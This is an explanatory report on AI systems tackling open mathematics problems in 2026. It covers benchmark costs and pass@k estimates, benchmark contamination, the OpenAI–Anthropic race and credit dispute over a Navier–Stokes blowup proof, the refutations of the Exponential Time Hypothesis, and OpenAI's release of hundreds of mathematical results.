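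Problem #548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by edges. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The conjecture is that, for k at most n, every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For k = 3, this means that in any graph with more than n/2 edges, two edges share a point.

Astra's proof is short. Take a graph with m edges, and count the ways to put its points in order and then pick a later point that is joined to the first. There are n − 1 positions for the later point. For each position, there are 2m ways to place the two ends of an edge and (n − 2)! ways to arrange the other points, which gives a total of

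2m × (n − 1)!

The new step is an induction showing that if the graph doesn't contain a particular tree with k points, this total is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing the total and this bound by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so a graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

Bloom thinks the proof of #571, about how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given pattern, is the hardest of the five. It is still unclear how the proof relates to the considerable earlier work on the problem. No complete solution was known for Astra to memorise, but a new proof can range from a small variation on a known method to a new idea, and experts need time to tell which. The repeated solutions suggest that Astra wasn't reciting a memorised solution, since its four proofs of #126 seem to use three different arguments, and its six disproofs of #74 also seem to use three.

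### Cost and repeated attempts

At $300 per conjecture, the main run would cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution, counting the 66 failures. The two successful attempts cost only $218 and $247.

The run spent more than this. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software priced Astra's usage at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch AI later corrected for this by excluding a disproof of #1 that had cost $405. Counting everything, the run cost roughly $37,000 and solved three problems, or about $12,000 each. The correction is imperfect because the software overstated Astra's remaining budget, and Astra might have worked differently with the true figure.

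Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts and got five solutions, at more than $44,000 each. The later attempts cost about $200,000 and solved three problems beyond the official two, at nearly $70,000 per extra problem. Most of that money went on problems that Astra never solved. Epoch AI completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 of the conjectures, 172 attempts in all, and none succeeded.

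Problems #548 and #571 show how to estimate pass@k from a few attempts. Astra solved each in one of three. Picking one of the three at random gives a success 1 time in 3, so the estimated pass@1 is 33%. There are three ways to pick two attempts, and two of them include the success, so the estimated pass@2 is 67%. Pass@3 is 100%, since all three attempts together include it. In general, if c of n attempts succeed, the estimate is

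pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures.

These estimates are probably too high, because #548 and #571 stand out only because Astra solved them. Suppose that 60 hard problems each had just a 1% chance of being solved per attempt. With three attempts at each, Astra would be expected to solve

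60 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 1.8

of them at least once. Those one or two problems would nearly always show one success in three, just like #548 and #571, although the true chance was 1%. So Astra's success rate on these two could be anywhere from very low to about even. A few more attempts at each would narrow this down. Its record on #74 and #126, by contrast, leaves little doubt that it can solve them reliably.

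Astra's score on the whole benchmark rises from 3% with one attempt to 7% when a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. Reporting the higher figure is reasonable when Lean can identify the correct proof, as long as the cost appears beside it. But more attempts don't help indefinitely. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on the original FrontierMath, the share of problems it solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%.

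### OEIS Open and OpenProblemBench

AI systems can score much higher on open problems that few people have studied. *OEIS Open* uses 492 conjectures from the online encyclopedia of number sequences. Google DeepMind's researchers had Gemini choose 500 that were interesting but not famous, then used AI to translate them into Lean, and later excluded eight. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references.

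With one attempt and a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, with the limit raised to $200, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. Even with a larger budget, these two models solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures. Open problems therefore vary widely in how hard they are for models.

The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. More elaborate software and access to the research literature made no difference. The models' average cost per solved conjecture was between $6 and $10, but this seems to leave out the failures, since the cost never exceeded $47 for any conjecture. If Claude Opus 4.8 spent the full $50 on each of its 345 failures, its 147 solutions cost about $127 each, counting the failures. That is about 80 times cheaper than a solution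 in the main run of FrontierMath Erdős.

The choice of checker slightly changed the score. Epoch AI originally used SafeVerify. When it rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with comparator, the score fell from 147 to 144. Five solutions no longer counted because of an unusual defect in the formal statements, while comparator accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory.

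*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 problems in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics from the research literature. Each model could work for up to 12 hours without internet access and then submitted a written solution. Four AI models independently judged every solution without a reference answer. The benchmark uses no verifiers or Lean proofs, so it can cover problems that are hard to formalize.

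GPT-6 Astra averaged 14.0%, and the six other models averaged between 2.4% and 7.0%. Astra came first with every judge, so its lead is fairly convincing, but individual judges credited it with anywhere from 9 to 15 solutions. The table shows how many of the 82 problems each judge considered solved, for five of the seven models.

| Model tested | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
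|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Of all the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the two OpenAI models their highest scores and the other three models their lowest. It may favour work that resembles its own. It may also be better at finding errors, which would lower the weaker models' scores most. The results can't separate these explanations, because no mathematicians marked the same solutions. A score of 14% from AI judges is therefore much weaker evidence than 3% from Lean, even ignoring the difference in problems.

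The software around the model also affected the results here. The same judge credited Qwen3.8-Max with solving seven problems in one harness and five in another. With internet access, it still solved five, but not all the same ones.

### When a benchmark problem is solved

An open-problem benchmark becomes less useful as its problems are solved. Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training, and the problem then tests memory as well as mathematics. The web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, less than two months after the announcement. Many of those solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that October.

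Results from newer models show how much a published solution helps. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 40 problems that people or AI had solved during 2026. With no access to outside sources, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, proved 7 of the 40 in Lean. With the live web, it proved 27. Across all the models, 167 of the 181 successes with web access involved fetching a published solution. On Erdős problem #152, all 28 attempts without the live web failed, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded, each after the model opened a page that led to the proof. The same models solved none of ten problems that were still open.

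GPT-6.1-sol's seven solutions also depended on the software repeatedly telling it to continue. Left alone, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually stopped within a few minutes, although they had three hours. The prompts raised GPT-6.1-sol's total from two solutions to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from none to four. A low score on open problems can therefore partly reflect a model stopping early.

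Epoch AI plans to deal with contamination by removing problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. As of late October, it had not needed to do this, because the models it had tested had published cutoffs no later than June. Removing problems will make the test harder as well as smaller, since the ones nobody has solved are likely to be the hardest. Without the 17 solved so far, 51 would remain, and GPT-6 Astra's official score on those is zero. A later model that solved two of the 51 would match Astra's total number of solutions, but on harder problems.

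A cutoff date may also be too lenient for the company that found a solution, because its next model can learn from the proof before anyone else sees it. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude any problem whose main mathematics came from an earlier model by the same company. With a June 2026 cutoff, this leaves 30 of the 40 problems for Anthropic's models but only 15 for OpenAI's, because OpenAI's models had solved so many of them. Without outside sources, GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of its 15 remaining problems and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of its 30. Two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in five, even if the two sets of problems were equally hard.

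## The race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem

FrontierMath Erdős gave each model a budget of $300 per conjecture. In the first week of September 2026, OpenAI used several million dollars' worth of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had already solved a comparable problem. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before.

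### What the problem asks

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

Here u is the velocity at each point, and the left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. On the right, differences in the pressure p push the piece, viscosity (ν) pulls its velocity towards that of the surrounding fluid, and f is any external force, such as gravity. A second equation is the condition that the fluid doesn't compress.

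The prize problem is to determine whether a fluid motion that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity or a blowup. No real fluid could do this, so a blowup would be a flaw in the equations as a description of fluids. Viscosity counteracts blowup by evening out differences in speed. Researchers often try ideas first on the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

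Infinite speed need not take infinite energy. Suppose a swirl of fluid shrinks to half its width in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its energy of motion halves. The equations allow the smaller swirl to go through the same motions in a quarter of the time. If the first halving takes one second, infinitely many of them take

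1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

The hard part is finding a motion that keeps shrinking like this while viscosity resists it.

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official statement of the problem, which lists four ways to solve it. Options A and B require a proof that, with no outside force, every smooth motion stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Options C and D require an example of a breakdown in the same two settings, but they allow a smooth outside force.

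OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin, and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. Some terms of the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

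Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised the strategy, which Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a smooth motion and add a much finer ripple shortly before the intended moment of blowup. They choose the ripple so that the combined motion still almost obeys the equations, and a tiny extra force makes up the difference. Then they add an even finer ripple in the same way, and so on for ever. In the limit the motion breaks down, but the extra forces add up to a well-behaved force.

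For the prize, the total force must be smooth, which means that its slope, the slope of its slope and so on must all exist. A ripple of height a and frequency N has a slope of about aN, and its mth derivative is about aN^m. Suppose the kth ripple in the force has frequency 10^k and height 2^−k. The heights add up to 1, but the slopes, about 5^k, grow without limit, so the force is rough. If the heights are 10^(−k²) instead, the mth derivatives are about 10^(km − k²). For every m, these shrink towards zero as k grows, so the force is smooth. By 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a messy force. A solution to the prize problem still needed a smooth force and viscosity, which the Euler equations leave out.

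### Rival firsts in July and August

The companies had been taking turns achieving firsts all summer. On Sunday 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. It disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and sending (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which it changes areas or volumes near each point, and here the factor is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. Alpöge's map, in three variables, has the factor −2 everywhere, where the minus sign means that it also turns shapes into mirror images. But it sends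 three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes one determinant and three substitutions. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that somebody had verified it in Lean before Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up on Monday. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it in a second proof language, Isabelle. By Tuesday, Alpöge's post had more than 20 million views.

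In late July Anthropic also published mathematical flaws that Claude had found in cryptographic algorithms. A few days later, on 1 August, OpenAI released ten results produced by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it was now "OpenAI's turn to flex". The results include a tighter limit on how densely balls can pack in high-dimensional space, the first proof that non-sofic groups exist (groups that simpler, finite ones cannot approximate in a certain way) and solutions to several Erdős problems.

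OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. That seems to be the total, or $200 per problem, although Willison took it as the cost of each problem. He also noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. In FrontierMath Erdős, failures made up most of the cost.

Some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI presented the results. OpenAI had first said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, which OpenAI's paper had presented as its own. The key step in the paper on non-sofic groups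 combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the non-sofic groups paper, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". OpenAI corrected the wording.

Later in the summer, an unreleased version of Claude produced a partial result on the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic did disclose failures in that case, reporting that none of the model's first 650 ideas had worked.

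### From a rumour to a proof

Tristan Buckmaster, who studies fluids at New York University, had by then been working with Alpöge for about a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster describes the work as a personal collaboration that involved neither man's employer. It went slowly until 15 August, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Lean verified the proof on 22 August. Buckmaster called the first version that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous proof he had ever read, and the two began rewriting it so that others could follow it.

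OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all six open ones, along with a few other well-known questions.

The rumour was wrong. The real result concerned the Euler equations, and it was a disproof. *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), eChai Ventures' dated collection of posts from all sides, includes an account by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who tried to find the rumour's origin. Every version he could trace led back to an OpenAI employee. In one version, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true. A post on X predicting that Anthropic would announce a Navier–Stokes solution drew 3.4 million views, though its author had no inside information.

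By his own account, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on Thursday 3 September to say that the rumour was probably about him and that he would soon publish. The mathematician asked for details so that they could avoid competing, and offered computing time. Buckmaster put off a conversation until the following week. So at least one person at OpenAI knew of the pair's work two days before the company had its proof, though the team running the agents may not have known.

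OpenAI's agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. The groups got different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that motion stays smooth and others trying to disprove this. OpenAI also set easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, which surprised the company. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. On Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

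The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the total would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same price, the work on Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million, which fits the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine.

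On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI proposed to Buckmaster and Alpöge that they release their results together, because it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster spoke to Bubeck twice that day, and the conversations went badly. Just before midnight on Monday, the pair released their papers on Euler and two related equations, with Lean proofs and a four-page statement by Buckmaster about the calls. OpenAI announced its own proof about twelve hours later, on Tuesday 8 September.

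As a test of the model, the run was better documented than most announced results of this kind, because OpenAI disclosed which Millennium problems it had tried. It reported solving one of the six, but it took agents off the other five, so those were hardly fair attempts. The staff also deserve some of the credit for the result. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared their role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups of agents. Bubeck says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. If so, the staff chose what the agents worked on and which ideas they shared, but contributed little of the mathematics.

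### What is still disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI began working on the problem after hearing a rumour. They disagree about what other information the company received and what Bubeck said on the phone. No independent body has examined the calls and messages, as TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* points out.

Buckmaster's suspicion starts with OpenAI's method. Hardly anyone else was trying to make the equations break down using a smooth force, and he did not believe that a model given only the problem would choose that approach within days. Scientific American reported his allegation that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of the pair's work. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI "did not use their prompt or models or proof". But Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes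 solution uses a method similar to the pair's.

The agents could have found that method without a leak. Options C and D are in the official statement, and a group told to prove one of them has to think about forces. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, which OpenAI's paper cites (European Mathematical Society, 2026). The similarity is therefore weak evidence of a leak. However, Kevin Bryan, a University of Toronto economist who was defending OpenAI, wrote that it had pursued a path partly because of rumours about a strategy that might work. He didn't say how he knew, and OpenAI's own account mentions only a rumour that the problems had been solved.

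The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that it accessed no specific user data. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster pointed out that training of the new model began on 28 August, after he and Alpöge had their result, and took this as an admission that OpenAI had used data from that period. But the start date of training doesn't show how recent the data is.

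If the drafts did enter the training data, they would be contamination that a web search could never reveal, but OpenAI could still provide evidence about this. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, explains that the company doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. TNW suggests finding out which plans the pair used, whether those plans allowed training, and what the agents' logs contain.

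Buckmaster and Bubeck's dispute over authorship is partly about which paper they were discussing. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for this on Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster should lead a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that rewrite. Buckmaster also says OpenAI proposed that he alone write up its proof, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Alpöge, who was not on the calls, wrote that he had overheard an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed only that the company had offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize.

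Bubeck admits he asked why Buckmaster would risk his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat. Bubeck has apologised for what he calls an extremely poor choice of words, and says he was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. The two also disagree about Anthropic's role. Bubeck says Buckmaster and Alpöge had admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic.

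### The proof without a force

Many experts thought OpenAI had solved the less interesting version of the problem, because they wanted to know whether a fluid could break down without a carefully designed force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls option C, which allows such a force, a loophole. On 18 September, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method could not work without the force. The case resembles Goodhart's law, in that OpenAI satisfied the official wording without answering the question these experts cared about. But Fefferman included option C in the official wording himself, and he told Quanta Magazine he was thrilled by the solution. Córdoba also points out that every known fluid is under some external force.

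The objection did leave open the possibility that the equations break down only when a force makes them. Alpöge and Buckmaster ruled this out on 20 November, with a Lean-verified proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes with no force at all. They had again made heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate motion that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, as the shrinking swirl does. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao considers the general strategy clear but the paper still in need of a proper rewrite. (Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as well.)

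Four results had by then settled the question for both sets of equations:

| Equations | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no viscosity) | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 7 September | OpenAI, 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI, 8 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster, 20 November |

OpenAI was first to satisfy the terms of the prize. Alpöge and Buckmaster were first to prove the version that most specialists cared about.

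### Why a rumour makes speed worth more

Mathematicians give priority to whoever proves a result first, and a second proof a week later earns much less credit. Suppose an ordinary effort would take 30 days and a rushed one 5 days, at an extra cost of $5 million. If a rival has an even chance of publishing within any period of h days, the chance of still being first after t days is

2^(−t/h)

With no sign of a rival, h might be ten years. Rushing then raises the chance of being first by about half a percentage point, so priority would have to be worth over $1 billion to justify the cost. If a rumour cuts h to two weeks, rushing raises the chance from 23% to 78%, and priority needs to be worth only about $9 million. These numbers are invented, but any rumour that a rival is nearly ready makes rushing easier to justify.

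A rumour also suggests that the problem is within reach. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents searching for it. The Navier–Stokes rumour didn't have to be true to get OpenAI to try, and OpenAI's new model was good enough to succeed.

### What being first pays

The $1 million prize can't explain OpenAI's spending. The computing cost several times that amount, and OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

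There is good evidence that publicity was a motive. OpenAI wrote that it released the proof to report on its models' progress, and Altman said the company had been "curious if ours could do it too". The Jacobian post's 20 million views show how large the audience can be. Before the announcement, Tao had warned against turning a problem that had inspired decades of mathematics into a viral post about benchmark progress. A similar worry was behind the Fields medallists' later protest.

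A striking result could plausibly attract mathematicians who want access to the model behind it, though there is little evidence that it does. Jacob Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI two months after he helped check its unit distance proof, but one person's move isn't enough to show that such results help with recruitment.

OpenAI is courting scientists as users. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announced free access for 100,000 researchers, part of an initiative that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) values at $250 million. OpenAI's August announcement of ten results opens by mentioning this programme, linking the proofs to the product. The Navier–Stokes race may have worked against that effort. Mills asks what happens when the company that supplies a scientist's tools can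 also spend far more than the scientist on the same problem. Researchers with unpublished ideas now have a reason to keep them out of Codex.

The role of investors is the most speculative part of the explanation. The viral post about Claude predicted an announcement before Anthropic's stock-market listing, but that was its author's guess. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's securities filing of 2 November lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, against $17 billion of revenue in the quarter. A company with such commitments needs investors to believe that its models will keep improving, and a famous theorem is easier to explain to them than a benchmark score. But these figures don't show that investors paid more because of a theorem.

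### How the race changed what people did

OpenAI and Altman both say that the rumour started the company's effort. The race also left Buckmaster and Alpöge without the weeks they had wanted for rewriting. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and blamed outside pressure. Tao also writes that external events forced the two to release their work early. Lean had already verified that the theorem was correct, but they lost the chance to publish a readable explanation.

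Another group may also have hurried. Within three hours of Buckmaster's release, Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced a singularity for the Euler equations without a force, saying she had just seen his announcement. Tao read the paper that morning and noted that it still lacked a rigorous proof of stability, which might take enormous further effort. However, Anandkumar's group had been working on the problem for much of the year and may have been about to publish anyway.

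Once it had the proof, OpenAI acted less like a company that only wanted to be first. It had a verified proof on Sunday but waited until Tuesday, and it offered to let the pair publish first. However, OpenAI knew by Sunday afternoon that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes, so it could let them publish first without losing the prize problem, which makes the wait less generous. Waiting still carried some risk, because the pair had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

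It remains conjecture that OpenAI copied the pair's route, trained on their drafts, or wanted Alpöge off the paper to deny Anthropic credit. The incentive makes each of these more plausible, but it isn't evidence that any of them happened.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Seven weeks later, the two companies reached another result at almost the same time. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables, each true or false, can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. Better algorithms lower the base, for instance to 1.5, but the number of steps still multiplies with each new variable. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that for some number c above 1, no algorithm can beat c^n. An algorithm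 that ran in 2^(n/log n) steps would refute it, because for large n that is smaller than c^n for every c above 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI released a manuscript and a Lean formalization. *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper names Claude as its only author. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) describes the discoveries as independent.

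Independent discoveries can still have linked release dates. Anthropic's model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. If Anthropic had been equally likely to publish on any day of the following four weeks, the chance of choosing the same day as OpenAI would have been 1 in 28. One company may have learned of the other's plans, or they may have agreed on a date. No documents support either explanation, but both fit the idea that a finished result loses value once a rival is ready to publish.

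The refutations also show that a company can be first to a result without gaining a usable algorithm. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm does not beat brute force until the input has more than 10^10000 variables. Since no customer will ever run either algorithm, the companies' benefit has to come from recognition or from what the results show about their models. Computer science does benefit, because hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis in order to show that other problems are hard.

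### Why both companies kept their cryptography methods secret

A company that always put priority first would publish its proof of a major discovery as soon as it could. Anthropic did publish in July, when it announced that Claude could find mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms themselves, where earlier it had found mistakes in the code that implements them. One attack was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that nobody had deployed HAWK and that the attack still takes exponential time, although it roughly halves the number of bits of security. For a scheme with 128 bits, that would mean about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. Publishing brought Anthropic attention and put no existing system at risk.

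On 5 December, by contrast, the two companies announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both also brought forward their own switch to newer US standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, to the first half of 2027.

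The incentive to publish first has limits, because a company that released a working attack on cryptography in use could do enormous damage and would get the blame. The joint statement also removed much of the reason to race, because both companies received credit on the same day and neither had to reveal its method. OpenAI had also proposed a joint announcement in September, but only after it had finished its own proof, and the two people it approached feared that it had used their work.

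Secrecy makes the result much harder to judge as a test of the models, because almost nobody can check these attacks, whereas anyone can check a theorem that comes with a Lean file. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. If Willison is right that a rumour can be enough to start a search, this confirmation gives other companies and governments a good reason to set their own agents looking for the same weaknesses.

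## OpenAI's release of 372 mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They came from the internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that the manuscripts form 372 groups, each of which can include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs.

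*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the new results came from one agent answering one prompt. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the top version of its public chatbot. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's earlier work on Navier–Stokes used about 10,000 agents and at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

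### What the manuscripts contain

OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which can be as quick to check as the one that disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Most of the others prove general statements, and a reader has to follow every step to check them.

The results cover most areas of mathematics. They include a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), looked through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems of the field there. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lists his own favourites in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One is a way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps,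 where the best earlier methods needed about n^2.373. For n = 10,000 that would be a threefold saving, if the hidden constants were equal. Another is a faster Fourier transform, which takes about

n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

steps instead of n × log n. On a trillion numbers, this saves less than one part in a trillion, again ignoring constants. It still broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

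OpenAI published Lean proofs for many of the results and promised to add more. By 8 October it had formalized 300 main results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives this as about 42% of the 719 manuscripts then in the collection. That isn't the share of the 372 groups with a checked main result, which would be about 81% if the 300 results all belonged to different groups. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems.

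OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts over a sign error, leaving 719, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics. The 17 affected manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but that counts only the errors found within a few days, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof to rule out others. Lean would have rejected a proof with a sign error, so the three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete formal proof.

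### The success rate

OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted approximately 4,000 problems. This gives a success rate of

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

or about 5.9% if only the fully solved problems count. Few announcements of AI mathematics have included even this much, but the figure is hard to interpret without the list of 4,000 problems. A 9% success rate on famous conjectures would be astonishing. On obscure conjectures about number sequences, like those in OEIS Open, it would be worse than public models managed in August.

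Leech and colleagues report that the apparent solutions include 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI's model attempted all 500, it solved 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. The other 282 results would then come from 3,500 problems, a rate of 8%. So either importance is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is for a model, or OpenAI left many lesser results out of the release. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, presumably on a different set of problems.

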